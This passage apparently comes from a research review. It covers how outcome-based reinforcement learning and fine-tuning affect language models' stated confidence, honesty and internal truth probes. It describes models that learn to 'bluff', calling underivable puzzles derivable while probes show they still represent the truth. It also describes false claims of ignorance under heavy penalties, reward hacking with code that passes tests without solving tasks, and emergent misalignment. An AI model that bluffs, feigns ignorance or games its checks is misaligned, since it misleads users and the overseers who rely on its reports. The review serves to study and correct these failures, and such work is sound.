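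| Answer-token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe on the final layer | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Separate fine-tuned classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

The answer-token probabilities were as overconfident as the stated figures, but they ranked correct answers above wrong ones 72% of the time. The trained model's output therefore contained information about its reliability that its stated confidence did not. The probe had a low ECE but ranked answers poorly, because it gave nearly every answer a confidence close to the average accuracy, like the imaginary model that always claims 60%. The classifier is a second 7-billion-weight model that reads the question and the answer, so it may be judging the answer for itself, and its success is weak evidence about the first model's inner confidence.

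When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the probe had an AUROC of 0.65 on mathematics, compared with 0.52 for the token probabilities. They suggest that a model commits to an answer during its written reasoning, so by the time it writes the answer out, it gives the answer's tokens a probability close to 1 whether or not the answer is right. Token probabilities measured at that point can miss earlier doubt. Damani and colleagues didn't report probe or token readings for the base model, so the table shows where information about reliability was after training but not how much training had removed.

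Other groups have also found overconfidence after this kind of training. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, measured the probability of the token that states a decision, and found much better calibration after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning on checked answers. This is compatible with the finding that instruction tuning harms calibration, because that finding compares fine-tuned models with base models, not with models trained by reinforcement learning. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the lack of a reward for calibration is not the only cause, because the gradients that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration.

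### A reward for honest confidence

A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring stated probabilities under which the best policy is to state the true one. The Brier score is a common example. It charges (q − o)², where q is the stated probability and o is 1 if the answer turns out correct and 0 if not. Suppose a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. The average charge is

0.7 · (1 − q)² + 0.3 · q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²,

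which is lowest at q = 0.7. The square matters. A rule that charged the plain distance between q and o would seem just as fair, but it rewards exaggeration.

| Stated probability | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier charge | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Average charge for plain distance | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Under the Brier score, raising confidence from 70% to 100% lowers the penalty a little when the answer is right and raises it a lot when the answer is wrong. If the penalty is instead the plain distance between stated confidence and the outcome, every extra point of confidence lowers or raises it by the same amount. Because the answer is right more often than not, claiming certainty then gives the lowest average penalty.

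With the Brier score alone, a model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty, while an honest attempt at the question above receives an average penalty of 0.21. Damani and colleagues remove this incentive by adding 1 to the reward for a correct answer. An answer with probability p of being right, given with a stated confidence of p, then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. The honest attempt earns an average of 0.49 and the deliberate mistake earns 0, so the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its real chance of being right.

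Training Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on HotpotQA gave an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69, with accuracy about one point lower than when only correctness was rewarded. On the six other tasks, its ECE was 0.21, which is still high but less than half that of the model rewarded only for correctness. Asking the correctness-only model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a number lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward. Bani-Harouni et al., in *Rewarding Doubt*, also reward calibrated stated confidence and report that the benefit carries over to tasks the model was not trained on.

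Such training may teach a model to report a confidence it already had, or to estimate its confidence from the type of question. The AUROC of 0.69 fits the first explanation because it is close to the 0.72 that Damani and colleagues found in the token probabilities of the model they had rewarded only for correctness. The second is also possible because the reward depends only on the stated number and the outcome. A model could score well by learning which types of question it tends to get wrong, without consulting any earlier estimate.

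*Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) takes the opposite approach, using DPO to match a model's stated confidence to its token probabilities without regard to accuracy. If the token probabilities are overconfident, the stated confidence will be too. The first method aims for calibration and this one for consistency, and a model can have either without the other.

### How GRPO undoes the reward

A good scoring rule can fail if the training algorithm distorts the rewards it gives. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division alone can make a model overconfident.

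Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a model samples three predictions of 70%, 80% and 90%. The reward is another proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.36, −0.22 and −0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If it doesn't, they are −1.20, −1.61 and −2.30, with a standard deviation of 0.45.

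| Prediction | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +0.06 | −0.54 |
| 80% | +0.03 | +0.10 |
| 90% | −0.09 | +0.44 |

Training favours the honest prediction of 70% without the division, but 90% with it. Bold predictions gain a little when the event happens and lose a lot when it doesn't, but the gains are divided by 0.10 and the losses by 0.45, so the gains are magnified far more. This imbalance grows as the predictions rise, which pushes them higher still.

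In a simulation with 20 types of event, each with its own true rate, GRPO drove the predictions to 1% or 99%, the lowest and highest values available. Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B on results from laboratory experiments to predict whether disrupting one gene in a cell would strongly affect a given property of the cell. GRPO gave an ECE of 0.29, while GRPO without the division, PPO and a third algorithm each gave 0.04. All four had nearly the same accuracy, and GRPO's AUROC was only slightly lower, at 0.69 against 0.72.

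So the model trained with standard GRPO still ranked the experiments nearly as well as the other models did, and the training mostly harmed the scale of its numbers. This suggests damage to stated confidence, though Bereket and Leskovec did not measure the model's activations. Their model also predicted events in the world, whereas the other experiments measure a model's confidence in its own answers. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) cites their result as the reason for dropping the division when training with a Brier reward.

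*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports several attempts to train Qwen3-14B with GRPO on a reward like Damani and colleagues'. In the longest run, stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 steps while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers tuned these runs only lightly, so they claim only that calibration didn't come easily. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a likely explanation. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model actually produces, and a model that always states about 92% confidence never produces the lower figure that would get a higher reward. The paper's remedy is to first train the model, with supervision, to use the whole range of confidence levels.

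### Choosing when to answer

A model can show its confidence by choosing whether to answer, instead of stating a number. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, put a target accuracy τ in the prompt and give the model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −τ/(1 − τ) for a wrong answer. If the model has a chance q of being right, its average reward for answering is (q − τ)/(1 − τ), so it should answer only when q is above τ. At a target of 75%, the reward for a wrong answer is −3, so the average reward for answering is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2 with an 80% chance of being right and 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 with a 70% chance.

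An earlier attempt with the same reward failed because the model abstained about equally often at every target. Its developers blamed the noise of training on many targets at once, and others argued that a single model lacks the capacity to follow them all. He and colleagues trace the failure to the division in GRPO. Take a group of eight attempts in which two abstain and six are wrong. The penalty for each wrong answer is 1 at a target of 50% and 9 at a target of 90%. After the division, the pushes are +1.73 for abstaining and −0.58 for answering in both cases, so the size of the penalty has no effect. It keeps some effect only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

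He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards for high targets as training went on, because the penalties there would otherwise dominate. Their version of Qwen3-4B-Base then responded to the target. Averaged over eight benchmarks, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions it abstained on from about 19% to about 49%, and the accuracy of its answers from about 68% to 81%. The model was still overconfident at the top of the range, where its accuracy fell short of the 90% requested.

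A rough calculation from these averages shows that the model tended to drop questions it was less likely to get right. Of every 100 questions, it answered 81 at the low target and got about 55 right, and at the high target it answered 51 and got about 41 right. It had therefore got about 14 of the 30 dropped questions right at the low target, an accuracy of around 46%, compared with 81% for those it kept. A flaw in the training algorithm is enough to explain why the earlier model did not respond to the target, so that failure need not mean it lacked a graded sense of its own reliability.

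## What does reinforcement learning on checked outcomes change?

A model can learn to make false claims even without a user to please, if training rewards some claims without checking them. Bottman and Oblomkov studied this with the code task described earlier, in which a test can confirm that a program is buggy but not that it is correct. They got their clearest results from logic puzzles, where they also probed the models after training.

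### A claim that pays without proof

Each puzzle has some facts, some rules and a goal. Suppose the facts are A and B, the goal is D, one rule derives C from A and B, and another derives D from C. Then D follows. If the second rule derives D from F instead, D doesn't follow, because there is no way to get F. Bottman and Oblomkov made every underivable puzzle this way, by changing one item in one rule of a derivable puzzle, so the two versions match in length, facts and number of rules. The real puzzles have 20 statements each.

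The model answers "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow from the facts. A program can check both, but Bottman and Oblomkov made the reward careless on one side, so that "derivable" would play the part that "correct" plays for code:

- "Derivable" with a valid proof earns 1.
- "Derivable" without a valid proof earns b, which was 0.6.
- "Underivable" with a valid list earns r, which they varied.
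- "Underivable" with a faulty list earns 0.

On an underivable puzzle, the answer "derivable" is false but always earns b. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a bluff. An honest attempt earns r only if its list is right, which happens with probability p, measured before the reinforcement learning. Their two main models were versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on such puzzles. One then trained on proofs two levels deep and the other on proofs three levels deep. At the start, they gave the honest verdict on 99% and 94% of underivable puzzles, respectively, and their lists were right 77% and 66% of the time.

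### When does bluffing pay?

GRPO reinforces the answers that score above their group's average. Suppose k of the n answers to one puzzle are bluffs and the rest are honest attempts. An attempt earns p·r on average, so the group's average reward is [k·b + (n − k)·p·r]/n. Subtracting this from what each kind of answer earns gives the average push on it:

bluff: (n − k)/n · (b − p·r)

attempt: k/n · (p·r − b)

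One push is positive exactly when the other is negative, so honest attempts gain ground whenever p·r is greater than b, or

p·r/b > 1.

If a group contains only bluffs, neither kind of answer gets a push, so training can't bring honest attempts back once they have disappeared.

The table shows this calculation for r/b = 1.39 and a group with two bluffs and six attempts. It compares the model for three-level proofs before and after some preliminary training raised its p from 0.66 to 0.77.

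| | Original model | After preliminary training |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| p·r/b | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Average reward for an attempt | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Reward for a bluff | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Push on each bluff | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Push on each attempt | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Honest verdicts after 160 steps, in three runs | 20%, 36%, 47% | 78%, 82%, 82% |

Two versions began almost equally honest, but after training with the same reward, one bluffed on most underivable puzzles while the other stayed mostly honest. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven conditions, covering logic, code and grade-school mathematics. Runs with a ratio well below 1 ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time, but no run with a ratio above 1 did.

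Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes models overconfident, so they left that step out. By their calculation, keeping it would have lowered the threshold for the two-level model to r = b, but they did not train a model that way.

In the mathematics condition, the unchecked answer was "I don't know". It earned 0, a right answer earned 1 and a wrong answer earned −λ. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining when λ is below p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is right. For a model with 1.5 billion weights that was right 70% of the time when it answered, this limit was 2.3. With λ set to four times the limit, both runs learned to abstain on at least 99% of new problems, including every problem that the model had solved in all eight attempts before training. This training therefore produced false claims of ignorance instead of overconfidence.

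### Why honesty can fall and then recover

The simple threshold uses p measured before training, but training with a real check improves the model's lists. Just below the threshold, bluffs crowd out attempts while the attempts are getting better, so the result depends on which happens faster. At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs of the two-level model lost much of their honesty, with one falling to 6%. All four then recovered to between 68% and 85%. By then p had risen to about 0.87, which put the ratio above 1.

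A control shows that the check made the difference. In the control, an honest verdict received reward r with probability p, whether or not the list was right. The expected reward at the start was the same, but a better list didn't increase the reward. All four control runs at 0.95 ended with at most 1% honest verdicts.

The simple threshold also leaves out the derivable puzzles. "Derivable" is the right answer to these, so training on them pushes the model toward the same word it uses to bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov compared gradients to measure how far this push carries over to underivable puzzles. In the two-level model, an update on a derivable puzzle moved the verdict on underivable puzzles about as much as an update on another underivable puzzle did. This is close to a change in d, the constant lean toward one answer in the Great Wall example.

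At first, then, the ratio has to exceed 1 by some margin before honesty rises. The margin shrinks as the model becomes unanimous on the derivable puzzles, because GRPO gets no training signal from unanimous groups. In runs just above the threshold, honesty therefore falls before it rises. The drop was mild on the puzzles, from 99% to between 84% and 94%, but severe on code. At a ratio of 1.25, the two code models' detection of buggy programs fell from about 65% to 0% and 7%, and had recovered only to 39% and 49% when training ended.

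Leaving the correct programs out of training removed the dip. After ten steps, the Qwen coder called 92% of buggy programs buggy, compared with 26% when training included correct programs. But by step 30, it also called every correct program buggy. A very large reward for the honest verdict has a similar effect, which explains the spillover onto correct programs described earlier. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, Cheng and colleagues similarly found in 2026 that after training a model against sycophancy with rewards for correct true-or-false verdicts, the share of true statements it called false rose from 38.5% to 51.5%.

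### Pay generously, then cut

These results suggest a way to train a model at a reward that would otherwise make it bluff:

1. Train with the real check and a generous r, so that the model survives and its attempts improve.
2. Measure the trained model's own success rate.
3. Cut r once the new rate, multiplied by the lower r/b, is above 1.

The right-hand column of the previous table shows the results of this schedule on three-level proofs. The preliminary training rewarded only verdicts with a valid proof or list, and after the reward cut the model stayed at least 67% honest at every evaluation in three runs. For the two-level model, Bottman and Oblomkov trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the reward to a level at which honesty had fallen as low as 6% in earlier runs. The model stayed between 89% and 99% honest, though they tried this only once. When the high-reward phase used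 the lottery, p didn't rise, and honesty dropped to 29% after the cut before recovering to 83%.

When either verdict can be proved, it is simpler to reward only valid proof. The preliminary training did this, and the models stayed 90% to 99.5% honest. This wouldn't work for the code task, because no test can prove a program correct.

### What the probe found in the models that collapsed

To test whether a collapsed model still distinguishes the two kinds of puzzle, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe on activations from the two-level model before reinforcement learning. They took the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its verdict. They used layer 27, about three quarters of the way through the model, because the probe did best there, with 99% accuracy on new puzzles. They then applied this probe, without retraining it, to the models trained with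 reinforcement learning, and also fitted a new probe to each of those models.

| | Runs that ended honest | Ten runs that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest verdicts on underivable puzzles | 68% to 100% | 0% to 1% |
| Accuracy of the refit probe | 97.5% to 99.6% | 97.5% to 98.8% |
| AUROC of the frozen probe | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Accuracy of the frozen probe at its old cutoff | 91% to 99.6% | 51% to 73% |
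| Average frozen score, underivable puzzles | −18 to −9 | +2 to +13 |

The probe labels a puzzle "derivable" if it scores above 0. In the collapsed models, the average underivable puzzle had moved above 0, while derivable puzzles scored much higher, at 22 to 27. This shift is why the frozen probe, as described earlier, ranked the puzzles well but mislabelled 55% to 98% of the underivable ones. Using the midpoint of each range, the underivable puzzles had moved a little over halfway toward the derivable ones.

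The harder puzzles gave a similar but weaker result. The probe for the three-level model was 90% accurate before training. In the six collapsed runs, the frozen probe's AUROC was 0.90 to 0.95, compared with about 0.97 in the honest runs. Refit probes recovered the information about as accurately as before training.

Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the collapsed models are bluffing, because they still represent the truth but have stopped reporting it. The refit probes support the claim that the models still represent the truth. But the shift in the frozen scores could also mean that training changed the models' estimates, so that they now treat an underivable puzzle as probably derivable, though still less likely to be so than a derivable one.

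Their figures offer some evidence for bluffing that they don't point out. One run ended with 35% honest verdicts, so the model called 65% of underivable puzzles derivable. At its old cutoff, the frozen probe was right on 87% of all test puzzles. Since about half of these were underivable, it mislabelled at most about a quarter of the underivable ones. In one collapsed model, the probe still labelled 45% of the underivable puzzles correctly, although the model gave the honest verdict on only 1%. The answers had therefore changed more than the probe's scores, as one would expect if at least part of the change were in the reporting rule. This inference assumes that the old cutoff still means what it did before training, which is disputed.

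### Three ways to tell a bluff from a changed estimate

The probe may also have the weakness that made one of Jayabahu's probes rank its test cases in reverse. Before training, the two-level model answered nearly every puzzle correctly, so the probe could have learned to detect either that the goal is derivable or that the model is about to write "derivable". A probe that detected only the upcoming word could still have a high AUROC in a collapsed model if the model writes "derivable" for every puzzle but with a smaller margin when the goal doesn't follow.

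A fairer probe for the puzzles would need training examples in which the wording does not predict the truth. Half of the prompts could ask whether the goal follows and the other half whether it fails to follow, so that "yes" would appear equally often with each truth value. If a probe fitted on this mixture before reinforcement learning still scored underivable puzzles below its cutoff in the collapsed models, the case for bluffing would be much stronger.

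Researchers could also test the collapsed model's estimate without asking for a verdict, by giving it the facts and rules and asking what follows from them. It should list the underivable goal more often than before if its estimate has moved, perhaps with an invented step leading to it, but no more often if the estimate is intact. The code runs give a hint that the models were bluffing. The collapsed Phi models rarely called a program buggy, but when they did, about 85% of their counterexamples worked, compared with 71% before training. These may have been the easiest programs, though, so the figure doesn't show that the models could still find the bugs they no longer reported.

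A third approach is to subtract the shift from the collapsed model's activation at layer 27 and let the remaining layers run. If the answer returned to "underivable", the damage would lie before that layer, and the later layers would still be using the old dividing line. If the answer stayed "derivable", training would also have changed how the later layers turn that activation into a verdict. This test would locate the change but couldn't show by itself what the change means, since layer 27 may already contain a draft of the answer.

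Even a clear result would reveal little about stored knowledge, because everything the model needs to solve a puzzle is in the prompt, as it was in the shop experiments. Training also affected all underivable puzzles at once, so if the estimate did move, it probably shifted toward "derivable" in general, which is different from learning a false fact about the world. The findings cover only models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights and 30 to 200 training steps, and the probe results come from a single 3-billion-weight model.

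### How much else does this training move?

In the puzzles, the reward encouraged false answers, but most outcome-based training rewards right answers, and several studies have looked at what this does to a model's activations. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of GRPO on mathematics. (This is a different Du from the one who compared truth and refusal directions.) They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary had 12,288 directions, called features, and each activation could use only 32 of them. They trained one dictionary on activations from the base model and all later checkpoints, so each feature kept the same meaning throughout and they could track how strongly it fired.

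The changes were gradual and concentrated near the output. The largest change in any feature's average strength was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27 of 28. Another analysis in the paper gives much larger changes for single features, up to 0.81, so the comparison between layers is more reliable than the absolute sizes. The features that grew stronger mostly fired on formatting, such as paragraph breaks, mathematical notation and the starts of new steps. Those that weakened fired on the objects and units in the problem and on connecting words.

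To test whether these features mattered, Du, Tang and colleagues added the strengthened ones to the activations of the model from before reinforcement learning. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5% to 19%, against 17.5% for the trained model. Accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5% to 33%. Most of the early gain therefore came from presenting answers in a form the checker would accept, although longer training did improve accuracy somewhat. In a related model built for mathematics, they took 29 problems that it solved only after reinforcement learning and found that the earlier version solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts. This fits the idea that training changed the model's reporting rule, but it concerns the ability to solve problems, not estimates of whether a statement is true.

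The dictionary also left about 52% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and any change in that part would not show up in the features. Even among the features it did capture, the overlap between the sets active before and after training fell to 0.72, where 1 means identical sets. The average feature changed little, but whatever the model uses to tell true from false could still have changed a lot, and the study didn't examine it.

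Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that someone else had trained with GRPO on grade-school mathematics. Nabi gave both models 400 prompts, half mathematics problems and half factual questions, and computed the direction that separates the two kinds at each layer. The average cosine similarity between the original model's directions and the trained model's was only 0.45, and at one layer it was 0.17. Yet probes fitted separately to each model separated the prompts perfectly.

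This direction separates kinds of question, not truth from falsehood, so its rotation doesn't show that a truth probe would rotate too. A classifier that saw only the words in the prompts reached an AUROC of 0.99, which makes the perfect scores less impressive. When a task is that easy, many directions separate the prompts equally well, so the choice among them is partly arbitrary. Even in the untrained model, the directions found by two methods had an average cosine of only 0.85. The fall to 0.45 goes well beyond that difference, so some real reorganization is likely. The activations for the same prompt also drifted apart, with a cosine of 0.49 in the last layer. Nabi had only the finished checkpoint, so nobody knows which training settings caused the change.

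The two studies can both be right. Du, Tang and colleagues measured how strongly fixed features fired on average, while Nabi measured the angle between newly fitted directions, and they used different models and amounts of training. Both found larger changes in activations toward the end of the network. In Bottman and Oblomkov's runs, the truth-related direction can't have rotated very far, because the frozen probe still ranked the puzzles well. Those runs were short, however, with a low learning rate and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A longer or less constrained run might look more like Nabi's.

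*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) comes closer to the question of truth by testing whether probes can detect errors in arithmetic reasoning. (RLVR, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, is another name for outcome-based reinforcement learning.) The probes' AUROC stayed about the same across training checkpoints for three types of error. At 16 of 17 layers, the variation between checkpoints was within noise, even though the model was getting more problems right on its first try. The token where the model writes its answer did change a lot. The paper concludes that error probes built on the base model should keep working after this kind of training. That follows only if the direction the probes use also stays the same, because newly fitted probes could score equally well after a large rotation.

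A model's answers can also change much more abruptly than the log-odds behind them. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the log-probabilities of words in a fixed set of reasoning texts changed almost linearly during training, and that activations behaved similarly. Suppose the log-odds of the honest verdict start at 4 and fall by 0.2 at each step. The chance of an honest answer starts at 98% and falls to 88% after 10 steps, 50% after 20 and 12% after 30. A model that always picks its likelier answer would switch from honest to dishonest around step 20, even though its log-odds fell steadily. One of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs followed a similar pattern, with honest verdicts falling from 95% at step 10 to 81%, 12% and 1% over the next 30 steps. Watching the log-odds during training would give an earlier warning than watching the verdicts.

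### When the training rewards cheating

A flawed reward program can also let a model earn full marks without doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Bottman and Oblomkov describe a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues that probed models after outcome-based training on such a task. When refitted to the trained models, probes built for the task still separated cheating code from honest code, but probes for deception in general did much worse.

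The task's own probes succeed, which shows that the activations still differ between cheating and honest code. This is a modest finding, because the two kinds of code also differ as text. The general probes can detect a cheat only if the model represents it in the same way as other deception. They may have failed because training weakened this connection, so that the model no longer treats its cheating as deceptive, or because the connection was weak from the start. Ying and colleagues' results make the second explanation plausible, since their probes for ordinary truth were already poor at detecting sycophantic answers in base models. Running the general probes on the same code before and after training would show which explanation is right.

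## Which kinds of training do change what a model treats as true?

In most of the experiments so far, training changed a model's answers more than it changed the readings of a truth probe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compared five ways of making a model say false things and found that some change both its answers and the probe readings. The main results come from Llama 3.3 70B, with repeats on Qwen3-8B.

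The researchers had the models play historical characters, because the historical record shows which false claims each character would have accepted. Charles Darwin would have accepted the false claim that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth, which is also false. If a model playing Darwin starts to represent only the aether claim as true, the likely cause is Darwin's opinions. For each of 15 characters, they had another language model write 120 false claims the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

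### Five ways to make a model say false things

- **Prompting** describes the character's era, manner and knowledge in the system prompt.
- **In-context examples** put up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life into the prompt, without giving the name.
- **Persona fine-tuning** is supervised fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers to everyday questions, such as whether people can truly change.
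- **Character training** has two stages. The first is DPO, in which the preferred answer comes from another model that follows a written description of the character, and the rejected answer is the model's own out-of-character reply. Supervised fine-tuning on self-descriptions in the character's voice follows.
- **Emergent misalignment** involves no character. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on about 7,000 examples of bad medical advice, after which 6% of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, up from none.

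When asked for its name, birthplace and occupation, Llama answered in character every time with the system prompt and 98.4% of the time after persona fine-tuning, but only about half the time with 32 in-context examples.

### A scale from false to true

Because training can shift or stretch a probe's scores, Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled each model's scores using ordinary factual statements as reference points:

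z(x) = (s(x) − m_F) / (m_T − m_F),

where s(x) is the raw score of claim x, m_F is the average score of false statements and m_T the average score of true ones. A claim that scores like a typical falsehood gets 0, and one that scores like a typical truth gets 1.

Suppose that before training, false statements score an average of −3 on the probe, true ones average 5, and the aether claim scores −1. The claim's calibrated score is 2/8 = 0.25. After training, the averages are −2 and 4, and the claim scores 1, so its calibrated score is 3/6 = 0.5. The shift is +0.25, a quarter of the distance from the average false statement to the average true one. For the three methods that change the weights, the researchers refit the probe on the trained model before calculating the shift.

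They also adapted two behavioural tests from Slocum and colleagues. In the first test, they wrote the false claim into the model's previous reply, had the user ask "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and counted how often the model defended the claim. In the second, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim and checked whether the model reasoned from it. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

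| Training | Claims the probe read | Shift toward "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | The character's false beliefs | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | The character's false beliefs | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | Denial of atrocities and praise for their perpetrators | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning changed what the model said but barely changed how the probe scored the character's beliefs. When a user questioned the aether, the model fine-tuned to play Darwin withdrew the claim but stayed in character, saying he was no physicist. By contrast, when a claim was true and already known in the character's time, the same models defended it 64.9% of the time. The probe also scored the characters' false beliefs close to other falsehoods when the persona came from prompting or in-context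 examples.

### Character training and the size of its shift

Of the five kinds of training, character training is the closest to preference training because it relies heavily on DPO. But its DPO pairs reward a character's voice and outlook, and none of them involve a user who wants to hear a particular answer. Sturgeon and colleagues measured the finished models, so the separate effect of DPO is unknown.

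Character training changed behaviour far more than it changed the probe's readings. The character-trained model defended its character's beliefs more than four times as often as the model did after persona fine-tuning, and about as often as the emergently misaligned model defended its claims. Its rate of denying modern facts that the character couldn't have known was 37.5 percentage points higher than the untrained model's. But its probe readings shifted less than half as much as the emergently misaligned model's.

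That shift is hard to pin down because the paper also gives +0.124 as a different quantity, the gap at layer 30 between the change for claims the character believed and the change for claims it rejected. Layer 30 is also a poor place to measure it, since the original probe, fitted on plain text, did no better than chance around that depth in Llama when the statements came in a chat format. At layer 56, where the probe still worked, the gap was +0.201 after character training, while persona fine-tuning moved the same measure by less than 0.04 either way. So the ranking of the two methods holds, but the +0.124 figure deserves little weight.

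Even at layer 56, the measured gap depends on the probe's reference points. The frozen probe gives a gap of only +0.04 with its original reference points, but +0.39 with reference points recalculated on the trained model. If the raw movement is the same in both calculations, the distance between ordinary true and false statements along the old direction must have shrunk to about a tenth of what it was, which makes the same movement look ten times larger. The direction of a refit probe also differed greatly from the original, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40, compared with 0.82 after persona fine-tuning. Character training therefore did change how the model represents truth, but we can't tell from these numbers how much more credence the model now gives the aether.

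### What emergent misalignment moved

The emergently misaligned models were trained on bad medical advice, yet the largest shifts were in claims about history. On Llama, false claims denying historical atrocities moved by +0.29 and praise for the people responsible by +0.27. Conspiracy theories moved by +0.16, while plain factual errors, such as a wrong capital city, moved by only +0.01. The two historical categories also moved most in Qwen3-8B (+0.16 and +0.13), and denial moved most in Qwen2.5-14B (+0.41). Some of the other categories are moral judgments, such as whether donating to charity wastes money, and shifts there may reflect a change in the model's values more than in what it treats as true.

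The truth direction rotated here too, with a cosine similarity of 0.58 between the original and refit probes on Llama. The frozen probe shows a shift of +0.48 for denial of atrocities, which is larger than the refit probe's shift. It should have been smaller if the refit probe had just found a new feature. This is good evidence that the activations themselves moved toward those for true statements on these claims.

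Whether the model now treats the claims as true depends on where they started. If they began near 0, a shift of 0.28 leaves them closer to typical falsehoods than to typical truths. But some false claims start higher. The characters' beliefs scored +0.43 after persona fine-tuning raised them by 0.05, so they started at about 0.38. A claim that rose by 0.28 from there would end at 0.66, closer to typical truths.

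A starting value of 0.38 also suggests that the probe partly tracks plausibility, since the aether is a better guess than most falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. They address a related worry, that the probe detects whether the character would endorse a claim, by training another probe to separate claims the character believed from those it rejected. This second probe was right 95.2% of the time, but its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. When they removed that direction from the activations of the character-trained Llama, 61% of the gap remained.

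The behavioural results for emergent misalignment are weaker evidence of belief than they appear in the table. The 56% and 82% defence rates cover 13 categories of claim. The models defended false claims at high rates in every category, including plain factual errors that the probe still classified as false. Across categories, the defence rate had no significant relation to the probe shift. The models also defended false claims more often than ordinary truths (56% against 35% for Llama), so a general tendency to defend any claim can't explain the results. They may have learned to defend falsehoods in particular, which would be a change in the reporting rule.

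### Does misalignment come from a belief that survives?

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) give a nearly opposite account of emergent misalignment, attributing it to training a model to say things it still represents as false. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on harmless wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. A mildly wrong trivia answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a very wrong one might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. With the mathematics training data, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst.

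They then changed individual facts, using 12 that the model knew well, and made two kinds of training data for each. For one, a model answered questions after being told to assert the false version and never admit it was false. For the other, the instructions described a coherent world in which the false version was true, along with its consequences. The researchers removed the instructions before fine-tuning, so both datasets contained only questions and answers that treated the false version as true.

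Afterwards, every model asserted the false fact. With the coherent story, probes usually scored the false version above the true one. With bare instructions, the true version often still scored higher, and the more it outscored the false version, the more misaligned the model became (a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another). The coherent story caused less misalignment than bare instructions for 11 of the 12 facts.

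This is a rare direct comparison of two datasets that teach the same false assertion but affect the internal estimate differently. The explanation of misalignment is less secure. In the experiment with graded wrongness, the probe became worse at distinguishing the trained answers from the truth as those answers became more wrong, yet misalignment still rose. The model's multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the right answers. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues explain both results by counting any disagreement between answers, probabilities and probe as "internal inconsistency", a definition broad enough to fit almost any pattern.

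Their findings don't necessarily conflict with the persona study. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues probed the facts in the training data, while Sturgeon and colleagues probed claims on other subjects. A model could keep its medical knowledge while becoming more receptive to false claims about history. Testing this would require probing both kinds of claim in the same model.

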